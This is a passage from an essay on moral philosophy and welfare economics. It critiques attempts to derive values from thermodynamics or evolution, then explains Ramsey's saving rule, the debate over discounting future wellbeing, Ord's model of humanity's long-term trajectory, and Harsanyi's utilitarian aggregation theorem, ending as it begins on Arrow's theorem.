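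In one simulation, a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swings up and balances upside down. As Hewitt explains in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (2013), it can move in more ways from there. Other simulations produced simple versions of tool use and cooperation. These results are interesting because nobody had programmed the behaviours as goals. But the simulated pendulum stands up because Wissner-Gross and Freer added the force, whereas a real one left alone hangs down, so the simulations don't show that nature pushes everything towards keeping more futures open.

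*Causal Entropic Forces* proposes a possible general model of adaptive behaviour, which describes what intelligent systems do. It does not claim that a more varied future is better. *S* has the same value whether the eight paths lead to eight good lives or eight ways of starving. Keeping options open is useful for almost any purpose, but someone who does nothing else will never marry or learn the cello, because each of those closes off some options.

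### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality described how things are and then, without explanation, started saying how they ought to be. Philosophers now usually put his point in terms of logic. A valid argument draws out what is already in its premises, so if the premises only describe how things are, nothing follows about what anyone ought to do.

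In odd cases an "ought" does follow from a fact, but not in a form anybody could act on. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Hume's point applies to effective accelerationism as follows:

1. The universe tends towards arrangements of matter that capture more free energy.
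2. We ought to help along whatever the universe tends towards.
3. Therefore, we ought to help civilisation capture more free energy.

The argument needs the second premise, which no physical theory could establish. That premise also looks false when stated explicitly. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

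Effective accelerationists could answer that resistance is futile, because more intelligent and energetic societies will outcompete the others. But if that were certain, there would be no point in urging anyone to help, and if it is only likely, we can still ask whether to prevent it, as we do with epidemics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have a stronger argument when they say that growth could bring huge benefits and that markets adapt to new technology better than central planners do. Both claims may be true, but the benefits would then justify the growth without any appeal to thermodynamics.

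### Fitness and Moore's open question

Evolution might seem a more promising source of values than thermodynamics, since it produced the creatures that have values. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*, by Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin, takes survival as the primary value. Once reproduction is included, survival becomes fitness, the probability that our genes or memes (ideas and customs people copy from one another) will still exist in future generations. Survival also requires progress, because whoever stops innovating eventually loses to those who continue.

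The three think that happiness is mostly a sign of fitness, so aiming for the greatest happiness is nearly the same as aiming for humanity's fitness. They think the main difference is the time-scale. Giving everyone opioids might make everyone happy today, but it couldn't last, so it is unacceptable under evolutionary values. Edgeworth would reject it too, since his integral covers the future. A miserable population that is extremely good at surviving better distinguishes the two aims, because it rates high on fitness and low on happiness.

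The best-known objection to defining goodness in terms of evolution comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). One of Moore's targets was Herbert Spencer, who seemed to him to treat "more evolved" as if it meant "better". With fitness in place of Spencer's phrase, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that "good" just means "fit".
2. Then "This is fit, but is it good?" means the same as "This is fit, but is it fit?", and nobody who understands the words could wonder about the answer.
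3. But people can wonder whether something fit is good.
4. Therefore, "good" does not mean "fit".

A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm and has sixty children by his patients is very successful by the standard of fitness, but it still makes sense to ask whether what he did was good. Moore thought the same argument worked against equating goodness with any natural property, including pleasure. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that no science can study, and called the mistake of identifying it with something else the "naturalistic fallacy".

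Principia Cybernetica Web mentions this fallacy and accepts that primary values "cannot be derived from nature". It says only that it takes survival as the primary value, so Moore's argument doesn't refute it, but does leave that choice without much support. The site also says that natural selection has an "implicit value" because it prefers some states to others. But selection only sorts states, as a sieve sorts stones by size, without valuing any of them.

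### Goodness and water

Naturalists, who think that goodness is a natural property, have a good reply to Moore. If somebody had explained the idea of H₂O to a competent speaker in 1700, she could have asked whether water was H₂O, and the answer would not have been obvious, even though water was H₂O. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that chemists discovered what water is by investigating the water in lakes and rivers, and that nobody could have learned it from the meaning of the word. So two words can name the same thing even if an open question shows that they differ in meaning.

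Richard Boyd applied this to ethics in 1988. He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These things tend to support one another. On this view, we learn what belongs in the cluster partly from experience, as we do in medicine.

The reply defeats Moore's argument as a general proof against naturalism, but it does little to support the proposals here. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained what they already knew about water, such as how it boils. A theory of goodness should likewise account for most of what we already recognise as good. Energy use does badly on this test, because a war can use more energy than peace. Fitness does better, since it helps explain why we value food, safety and love. But it explains greed and aggression equally well, as Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin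 acknowledge.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a difficulty for Boyd's view in the early 1990s. If people on another planet used the word "water" for a different liquid, we would say they were talking about something else. Their word "good" might also track a different natural property from ours, even though they used it as we do, to praise things and decide what to do. If they then called something good that we call bad, most of us would say they disagreed with us. If that is right, "good" doesn't work like "water". Naturalists can answer that our reactions to such remote cases are poor evidence, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

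### What can last

Another naturalist reply, which doesn't require a definition of goodness, is that facts about nature limit what anyone can successfully aim for, even if they can't tell us what to aim for. For example, a civilisation can't keep pursuing an aim that destroys it. Principia Cybernetica Web makes this argument in the more modest part of its proposal, which is that values must be consistent with natural selection whatever their source.

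This is reasonable as a constraint, but it excludes fairly few aims. A religious order can require celibacy and still last for centuries by recruiting outsiders. Cruel and kind societies have both lasted a long time. The constraint also doesn't rank the aims that remain, which a formula of purpose has to do.

Some writers also try to derive a ranking from persistence. According to the online essay *What "Vote on Values" Actually Does*, physics leaves civilisation with a single "non-arbitrary telos", or purpose, which is to go on generating organised complexity for as long as possible. On this view, voters can decide where to build a park but should have no say over the purpose itself. The essay contrasts this aim with the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who regards adaptiveness as our deepest value and suggests goals such as reaching the stars as early as possible. It objects that adaptiveness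 is circular, because whatever survived was adaptive by definition. Biologists usually avoid this circularity by defining fitness as a tendency to survive and reproduce, so two identical twins were equally fit even if lightning kills one of them.

A companion essay, *Flourishing Is Maximum Safety Margin*, gives the derivation. In each area that matters for survival, such as food or defence, a civilisation has a capacity *C* and a minimum *C*ₘᵢₙ below which it fails. Its safety margin there is:

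*M* = *C* − *C*ₘᵢₙ

A civilisation survives as long as its margin in every area stays above zero. If the margins are 15 for defence, 2 for food and 1 for disease control, doubling the army does nothing about the most likely cause of collapse, which is disease. Reserves also run down, because everything decays without upkeep, and nobody can predict which area the next shock will hit. So the civilisation has to keep creating new abilities of many kinds. The essay includes art and philosophy among these, because they explore possibilities no planner would have thought to fund. Its example of a society that couldn't adapt is Sparta, which organised itself for war. Whatever the rate of growth in complexity, some shock would overwhelm it, so the civilisation should choose the highest rate it can sustain.

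The argument for varied abilities and spare capacity is sensible, but the last step doesn't follow. Some shock would overwhelm even a society growing at the highest sustainable rate, so the worst case is the same at any rate of growth. The claim that faster is always safer also requires that growth never create dangers of its own, and a society that can engineer viruses faces a danger its ancestors did not. "Organised complexity" would also need a measure, and any measure would be a proxy that people could raise without getting more of what they wanted.

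The essay also identifies this state with flourishing, on the grounds that flourishing is what a large safety margin feels like from the inside. But it says its result about survival holds whether or not one accepts this identification, so the result can't support it. Cyanobacteria have survived for more than two billion years, through every mass extinction, without art or philosophy. They may be too limited to survive what is coming, but that wouldn't settle whether they have been flourishing in the meantime.

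The essay's closing sentence describes flourishing as a requirement for "any system that intends to persist". Because this requirement is conditional on wanting to survive, the argument avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is", the step Hume questioned. People who want to survive can learn something from physics about how to do it, but physics can't establish that they should want to, or how much of anything else they should give up for it. A short civilisation full of good lives might be better than a long one full of bad lives, and both essays would need an ethical premise to deny that.

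Still, almost any aim gives a civilisation a reason to survive, because an extinct civilisation can't pursue it. Edgeworth's integral already reflects this, since extinction sets every later term to zero, which is a loss whenever later lives would have contained more pleasure than pain.

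## Ramsey's saving rule and Ord's trajectories of humanity

Edgeworth's integral runs to the indefinite future, and if humanity never dies out, the total may be infinite. Suppose one history contains 5 units of wellbeing every year for ever and another contains 6. The second is better in every year, but both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the two histories by their totals.

Frank Ramsey (1928), a 25-year-old Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, found a way round this while working on a more practical question. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, he asked how much of its income a nation should save. A nation that saves consumes less now and builds up capital, such as factories and railways, which gives it more income later. Ramsey imagined a community that lasts for ever, with a constant population and a constant capacity for enjoyment. He assumed that no war would destroy its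 capital and no selfish generation would squander it. He ignored how the community divides its income among its members, and simply added together the enjoyment of different times.

The usual way to keep an endless sum finite is to discount, which means giving enjoyment less weight the later it comes. Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

### The shortfall from Bliss

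Ramsey added up how far enjoyment falls short of the best possible, rather than enjoyment itself. He thought that economic causes alone could never raise the rate of enjoyment beyond some finite limit. "Bliss" was his name for the highest rate that the community could reach or approach ever more closely.

Suppose Bliss is 10 units a year, and a community that now enjoys 7 has three plans. If it saves nothing, it falls short by 3 every year forever, so its total shortfall is infinite. If it saves moderately, its yearly shortfalls might be 4, 2, 1, 1/2 and so on, which add up to 8. If it saves hard, they might be 5, 1, 1/5, 1/25 and so on, which add up to 6.25. Saving hard is the best plan, although it has the worst first year.

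Over any fixed number of years, the plan with the smallest total shortfall also has the largest total enjoyment, because each year's shortfall is 10 minus that year's enjoyment. Ramsey therefore kept Edgeworth's idea that a unit of enjoyment is equally good whenever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) praises his "moral integrity" for this, since discounting later enjoyment would have been much easier.

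The method works only if enjoyment approaches Bliss quickly enough. Yearly shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. In 1965 the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker dealt with such cases by comparing running totals. On their test, one history is better than another if its running total eventually catches up and never falls behind again. For example, 6 units of enjoyment a year for ever is better than 5.

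Even this test doesn't always pick out a best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from David Gale, in which infinitely many generations live off one cake that neither spoils nor grows. If extra cake does more good for those who have less, we can improve any unequal division by evening it out. But the only equal division gives every generation nothing, which is the worst division.

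### Deriving the rule

In Ramsey's own problem capital is productive, so a best plan can exist. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed him a short way to find it. Let *x* be the amount the nation consumes in a year and *z* the amount it saves. *U*(*x*) is the enjoyment it gets from consuming *x*, and *B* is Bliss. The marginal utility of consumption, *u*(*x*), is the extra enjoyment from consuming one more pound. Leaving out the unpleasantness of work, which Ramsey included, the argument runs:

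1. If the nation spends one pound more this year, it gains *u*(*x*).
2. It also saves one pound less, so it needs about 1/*z* of a year longer to build up the capital it would have had by the end of the year. If it normally saves £100, for example, the delay is a hundredth of a year.
3. Its whole progress towards Bliss then happens 1/*z* of a year later. Over all time, it spends 1/*z* of a year more at its present level of enjoyment and 1/*z* of a year less at Bliss, so it loses (*B* − *U*(*x*))/*z*.
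4. If the nation is already saving the best amount, the gain and the loss are equal. Otherwise it could do better by saving slightly more or slightly less.

Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying both by *z* gives Ramsey's rule:

*z* × *u*(*x*) = *B* − *U*(*x*)

Saving times the marginal utility of consumption should equal the shortfall from Bliss.

To get a number out of the rule, we need a particular *U*. Let *U*(*x*) = −1/*x*, which is negative but rises towards 0 as consumption grows, so Bliss is 0. Marginal utility is then 1/*x*², which means that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter. The rule becomes:

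*z*/*x*² = 1/*x*

So *z* = *x*. The nation should save as much as it consumes, which is half of its income.

We can check this by trying other shares. Suppose income starts at 100 a year and comes entirely from capital, which always earns 5%. A nation that saves half consumes 50 in the first year, and its consumption grows by 2.5% a year. Its shortfall is 1/50 in the first year, and the shortfalls from all years add up to 1/50 ÷ 0.025, or 0.8.

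| Share saved | Consumption at first | Growth a year | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0.5% | 2.22 |
| 30% | 70 | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 30 | 3.5% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5% | 2.22 |

The table also helps explain why the share to save doesn't depend on the rate of interest, which Ramsey considered the rule's most remarkable feature. If capital earned 10% instead of 5%, every number in the last column would halve, and 50% would still be the best share. Higher interest makes each pound saved more productive, but it also means the nation will get rich without saving so much.

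### A rule that demands too much

A nation that had been consuming its whole income of 100 would have to cut consumption to 50 at once, and consumption would take 28 years to return to 100. Ramsey admitted that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He gave the example of a family whose utility rises from 2 on £150 a year to 8, which is Bliss, on £5,000. With an income of £500, it could reach a utility of 5 by spending everything, but the rule tells it to spend about £200 and save £300. Its utility is then 3, which is 5 short of Bliss, and spending an extra pound would add about 1/60. This satisfies the rule because the amount saved multiplied by the utility of an extra pound, 300 × 1/60, equals the shortfall of 5.

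Ramsey considered whether his simplifying assumptions had distorted the answer. A growing population would be a reason to save even more. Inventions could justify saving more, because they may create new needs worth saving for, or less, because they make future income easier to earn. He thought the most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved.

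Ramsey's paper made little impression at first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists in the Great Depression had little interest in the distant future because they were trying to get idle people and factories back to work. Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, adds that few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found his highly formal answer convincing, and that it was forgotten for about thirty-five years. David Cass's 1965 version became a standard model of economic growth. Orazio Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, reports that Cass read Ramsey only after writing the first chapter of his thesis, and was embarrassed that people kept citing his own paper.

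When economists returned to the problem, the high saving rate became one of the main objections to treating all generations equally. Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible-looking assumptions people would have to save more than two-thirds of their income. Critics often complain that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to the poor. Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, notes that the complaint has more force here, because the people who sacrifice are poorer than those who benefit.

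Under Ramsey's rule, the best share of income to save depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If marginal utility is proportional to 1/*x*^α and capital earns a constant return, that share is 1/α. It is a half in the example above, where α = 2, and a quarter when α = 4. As α falls to 1, utility becomes the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, and the share rises to 100%, so the nation would never consume anything.

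The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs this model with the values that three economists chose for their studies of climate change, assuming that capital earns 5%. William Cline's values (α = 1.5 and no discounting) imply that a nation should save 67% of its income. William Nordhaus's (α = 1, with wellbeing discounted at 3% a year) imply 40%. Nicholas Stern's (α = 1, with wellbeing discounted at 0.1% a year) imply 98%, which the entry calls "outlandish", especially since even the poorest nation would have to save that much. The three economists used more complicated models and did not recommend these saving rates.

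Some economists conclude that α must be higher than Arrow and others assumed. They may be right, but Greaves explains that in the standard models α sets the degree of aversion to risk, to inequality between people alive today and to inequality between generations. Someone could reasonably care a great deal about one of these and little about the others. And if we raise α until the saving rate looks acceptable, we are using our opinions about saving to choose α, when the formula was supposed to determine how much to save.

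### Giving less weight to later wellbeing

Ramsey did study discounting in the second half of his paper, despite disapproving of it. Economists call it pure time preference when the discount applies to wellbeing itself, merely because the wellbeing comes later. With a constant rate ρ, the weight of wellbeing *t* years from now is:

*e*^(−ρ*t*)

Ramsey used the example of a rate that halves the weight every hundred years, or about 0.7% a year. The table compares it with the rates Stern and Nordhaus used. The last column gives the share of income to save if utility is −1/*x* and capital earns 5%.

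| Rate a year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 0.90 | 0.61 | 49% |
| 0.7% (Ramsey's illustration) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 43% |
| 3% (Nordhaus) | 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 20% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, sparing one person a day of pain now counts as better than sparing three million people the same pain in 500 years. Ramsey found that if the discount rate is higher than the return on capital, consumption falls towards the barest subsistence, because the community runs down its capital and borrows as much as it can. He also worked out what would happen if families lived for ever and discounted at different rates. Eventually the patient families would reach Bliss and the rest would barely survive.

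Discounting money is much less controversial. If people will be richer in the future, an extra pound will do them less good. The best plan in Ramsey's model satisfies an equation that economists now call the Ramsey Rule, where *r* is the return on capital and *g* is the growth rate of consumption:

*r* = ρ + α*g*

If consumption grows by 2% a year and α is 2, we should discount future pounds at 4% a year even if we don't discount wellbeing.

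Most philosophers in this debate, and some economists, reject pure time preference. Roy Harrod called it a polite name for "rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Their basic argument is that curing a headache does the same amount of good in any year. Greaves also reports an argument from the Pareto principle. If Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with everyone else equally well off either way, it seems clearly better for her to live later. But a discounted sum can rank that history as worse.

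Discounting also has awkward implications for the past. If the weight rises as we go back in time, then at 3% a year a death three hundred years ago was about 8,000 times as bad as a death today. If we discount only the future, our judgments change as time passes. In Greaves's example, Ben prefers on Monday to have one doughnut on Tuesday instead of two on Wednesday. By Wednesday, Tuesday has passed and he no longer discounts either day, so he wishes he had chosen the two doughnuts. He could have predicted this on Monday. But Greaves points out that he never tries to reverse his decision while he still can, which would be a more serious inconsistency.

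Arrow defended discounting by arguing that morality lets people favour their own generation, just as it lets them favour their children over strangers. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, among others, reply that this concerns what people are obliged to do. A parent can buy her daughter a bicycle without believing that the daughter's happiness is more valuable than another child's. A formula of purpose ranks histories, so it should leave out the permission to favour one's own generation. Arrow could say that he wanted a function to guide decisions, not to measure value. Even then, a constant discount rate is a strange way to express partiality, because most of us don't care more about strangers living 400 years from now than about those living in 500 years.

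The complaint about excessive saving isn't a good argument for discounting either. It has force because later generations will be richer, but pure time preference reduces their weight even if they are poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple model in which production depends on a resource that runs out. The best plan in that model lets consumption dwindle towards nothing if future welfare is discounted, but has it grow indefinitely otherwise. A higher α addresses the complaint better because it gives less weight to benefits for rich people and more to benefits for poor people, whenever they live.

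There is also a mathematical argument for discounting. Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that no numerical function can rank all endless streams of wellbeing while meeting three attractive conditions:

- It treats every generation alike.
- It gives a higher value whenever some generation is better off and none is worse off.
- It gives similar values to similar streams.

Many economists give up the equal treatment of generations, but one could instead give up the requirement of similar values, or point out that humanity won't last for ever. Partha Dasgupta's reply is the most useful in practice: even if the theorem means we must discount, a rate as tiny as 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year would be enough. The theorem therefore does not support a rate of 3%, or even 0.1%.

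Others argue that governments should respect the preferences of the people they represent, who do seem to discount the future. But the evidence for this discounting is mostly about people's own lives. In experiments that Toby Ord cites, people were roughly indifferent about when others would benefit.

The best reason for giving the future less weight is that later people might not exist, which is separate from pure time preference. Henry Sidgwick accepted this reason, although he thought that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of her happiness. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has a 61% chance of surviving for 500 years, which is the weight in Stern's row of the table. But the chance of survival should then depend on the evidence about asteroids, wars and other risks, and people could raise it by making themselves safer.

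Ramsey had once taken a different view. Speaking in 1925 to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, he said that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Partha Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey later changed his mind or was on his best behaviour for a journal. Dasgupta prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was describing his personal attitude in the talk and public policy in the paper.

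### The area under humanity's curve

Ramsey looked for the best path through time. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's path as a curve and asks how much better or worse a small change would make it. The horizontal axis is time, and the height *v*(*t*) is the value that humanity achieves per year at time *t*. If humanity's future lasts τ years, its total value is the area under the curve from now until the end:

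*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) *dt* = *v̄* × τ

Here *v̄* is the average value per year. If the height is happiness minus suffering, this is Edgeworth's integral with an end date. But the height could also include knowledge, art or the badness of inequality at a given time. Ord doesn't discount, and he avoids infinite sums by assuming τ is finite, though possibly very large. A typical species lasts about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion.

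The framework requires that value be at least roughly quantitative and that each bit of value have a date. The second requirement excludes some views, such as the view that we should maximise the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. It also rules out any preference for histories that improve, because reversing a curve that rises from 10 to 30 doesn't change the area under it.

Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement shifts it left, so humanity reaches every later stage a few years sooner. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so progress is permanently faster. A gain raises it by a fixed amount at every time, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage.

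Suppose that humanity will last another 1,000 years and that its value per year will rise steadily from 10 to 30. The average is 20, so the total is 20,000. The table gives the approximate effect of each change on the total, and then the effect if humanity instead lasts 10,000 years and its value per year rises from 10 to 30 over that longer period.

| Change | If humanity lasts 1,000 years | If it lasts 10,000 years |
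|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 10 years, same end date | +200 | +200 |
| Advancement of 10 years, end also 10 years earlier | −100 | −100 |
| Speed-up of 1%, same end date | +100 | +1,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end also comes sooner | −200 | −2,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 a year | +100 | +1,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | +200 | +2,000 |

An advancement skips the next ten years, which would have been worth about 10 each. If the end date stays the same, perhaps because an asteroid will hit whatever we do, humanity gets ten extra years at the end worth about 30 each, so it loses 100 and gains 300. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with some technology, faster progress may bring that date forward too, and then humanity loses the 100 and gains nothing. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes this as skipping a year at the current quality of life and never replacing it. So people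 who want to speed up progress in general need a view about what will end humanity.

Although an advancement is a permanent shift, the size of its effect doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, except that a longer future may reach greater heights. A higher chance of survival is worth more the longer humanity could last. Suppose that in the 1,000-year example humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, and that its future is worth nothing if it doesn't. The future's expected value is then 16,000, and raising the chance to 81% adds 200. Under the same risk, the 1% enhancement would add only 160, because it has no effect if humanity dies out first.

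Ord uses this to compare progress with safety. If humanity could last a million years and spends most of them on a high plateau, advancing everything by one year is about as valuable as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take a year's effort from all of humanity. Progress in particular areas, such as defensive technology, could still do more good if it also makes a catastrophe less likely.

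It is also hard to know whether a change is permanent. Someone who makes a scientific discovery usually brings it forward by only a few years, because somebody else would have made it later. Even agriculture, which looks like an enormous speed-up, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors may have produced only an advancement. According to Ord, saving something irreplaceable from destruction is more plausibly a permanent gain. Better values might count as an enhancement if humanity's values eventually become fixed.

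In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, William MacAskill objects to how Ord models existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A civilisation could lose its potential without dying out, for instance under a permanent dictatorship, so a 20% existential risk doesn't imply an 80% chance of survival. MacAskill would rather separate making the future longer (τ) from making it better on average (*v̄*). His division seems more useful, because someone who expects the average to be negative has no reason to want a longer future.

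Ord acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. It compares individual trajectories, but we can never be sure which one an action will produce, so a fuller version would compare probability distributions over them. It covers only small changes, not the larger ones that may matter most. It also excludes the parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break.

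The framework also doesn't determine the height of the curve. If humanity settles a second planet and its population doubles, one person may think the value per year doubles too, while another may think it hardly changes. They would draw very different curves for the same history, and could disagree about whether to settle the planet. Edgeworth and Ramsey would have added up the enjoyment of everyone alive, but measuring the area under a curve or the shortfall from Bliss gives us no reason to add across people.

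## Harsanyi's argument for adding up individual utilities

Hutcheson, Bentham and Edgeworth all added one person's happiness to another's without giving much of a reason. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad tendencies for everyone, but never explained why they should add them. Mill did little more than assert that because each person's happiness is good for that person, everyone's happiness is good for people as a whole.

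The economist John Harsanyi finally gave an argument for adding up individual utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He derived the sum from premises about risk and unanimity, none of which involves addition across people.

### The theorem

Harsanyi considered a fixed group of people and lotteries over what might happen to them. A lottery here is any set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery between getting wet and staying dry. His premises are:

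1. Each person's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

He proved that social value *W* must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Each *u* is one person's utility, on the kind of scale we built from the traveller's choices among lotteries. Each *a* is a weight, and *b* is a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

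The first two premises rest on four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other, which some philosophers doubt. Transitivity rules out circular rankings. Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, if the other 50% would bring her the same thing either way. Continuity means that a small enough chance of anything, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Mill's higher pleasures would violate continuity if the slightest chance of one were better than any amount of a lower pleasure for certain.

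Real people often violate these axioms. Harsanyi therefore used the preferences they would have with perfect information, logic and care. Broome and many other philosophers replace preferences with what is better or worse for each person, which makes the theorem a claim about how personal good determines general good.

The third premise, Pareto indifference, expresses Harsanyi's individualism. He wanted to exclude any interests of a state or a culture apart from those of its members. Someone who thinks a Vermeer has value in an empty universe would reject the premise, because it implies that two histories are equally good if they are equally good for everyone, even if the painting survives in only one of them.

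Pareto indifference alone is a weak condition because it allows negative weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) includes a proof of the theorem and notes that if people's preferences are diverse enough, any ranking that obeys the axioms is some linear combination of their utilities. Suppose Priya wants only option X and Tom wants only option Y, so both have utility 0 for option Z. A ranking that puts Z at the top still satisfies all three premises, with a weight of −1 on each person's utility. Harsanyi therefore suggested adding the full Pareto principle, which favours whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. This makes every weight positive.

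### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs only coin tosses. Here is a condensed version of it. Put Priya's worst outcome at 0 on her scale and her best at 1, and do the same for Tom. Let *W*(*p*, *t*) be the social value when her utility is *p* and his is *t*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two ways of using a coin:

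| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Priya *p*, Tom *t* | Both 0 |
| Apart | Priya *p*, Tom 0 | Priya 0, Tom *t* |

1. Priya has an even chance of *p* or 0 in both rows, so she is indifferent between them. So is Tom, who has an even chance of *t* or 0.
2. By Pareto indifference, the two rows are equally good for society.
3. Since the social ranking obeys the axioms, we can work out the expected value of each row. This gives ½*W*(*p*, *t*) = ½*W*(*p*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *t*), so *W*(*p*, *t*) = *W*(*p*, 0) + *W*(0, *t*).
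4. Priya is indifferent between having *p* for certain and having a probability *p* of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. If Tom stays at 0 throughout, society is indifferent too, so *W*(*p*, 0) = *p* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Tom.
5. If we call *W*(1, 0) Priya's weight and *W*(0, 1) Tom's, social value is her weight times *p* plus his weight times *t*.

The addition comes from probability theory, where we calculate the value of a lottery by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Pareto indifference lets us exchange an outcome in which two people gain together for two outcomes in which they gain separately. Anyone who cares about equality should object to step 2. If *p* and *t* are equal, Priya and Tom always end up equal in the top row and never in the bottom row, but the premise requires society to be indifferent between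 the two rows.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for Priya can occur alongside any outcome for Tom. Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992, after Michael Resnik pointed it out. Other proofs avoid it, but they don't always yield a unique set of weights. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

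### Where the weights come from

Suppose Priya and Tom are choosing a holiday together. The sea gives her a utility of 1 and him 0, the mountains give her 0 and him 1, and a city gives each of them 0.6. With equal weights of 0.5, the city has the highest total, at 0.6 against 0.5 for each of the other two. With weights of 0.8 for Priya and 0.2 for Tom, the sea has the highest total, at 0.8. Both sets of weights are consistent with the theorem.

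We can't simply insist on equal weights, because the units are arbitrary. If we put Priya's best outcome at 10 instead of 1, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was and nothing else changes. Putting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 before adding would give the same weight to someone choosing between agony and health as to someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. It follows that the same utility function can be used for everyone. The principle requires us to know when two people are equally well off, and Robbins thought no observation could support such a judgement. The philosopher Nebel describes Broome's view that the theorem itself gives us a basis for comparing people. When we decide whether a benefit to Priya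 counts for more than a benefit to Tom, we are already making that comparison.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He held that someone's moral judgements are the preferences she would have if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she is rational, she will maximise her expected utility, which is the average over everybody:

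*W* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the sum. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an online essay, notes that Harsanyi thought no further ethical postulate was needed to reach it.

However, this impartial observer still has to put everyone's utilities on her own scale. Suppose Priya's options range from a dull holiday to a good one, and Tom's from chronic pain to health. One observer might think that moving from Tom's worst option to his best matters three times as much as the same move for Priya, while another might say thirty times. Both would assume an equal chance of being Priya or Tom, which prevents favouritism but doesn't determine how much each stands to gain.

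Harsanyi thought that ordinary scientific reasoning could narrow the disagreement. If two people are alike in everything we can observe, he argued, it goes against inductive logic to suppose that one has a greater capacity for satisfaction. He applied the same reasoning, less firmly, to people who differ in a way that no evidence links to satisfaction, such as their sex. This is a reasonable answer to Edgeworth, who had assumed such differences.

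Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. But he didn't let them use probabilities, and he argued that they would choose whatever makes the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. Harsanyi replied in 1975 with the example of someone in New York who is offered a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. To take the better job she would have to fly, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York however small the risk.

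### Arrow's theorem

Four years before Harsanyi's paper, Kenneth Arrow had shown in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) how little can be done with individual rankings alone. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking. He proved that if there are at least three options, no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

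- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, society does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
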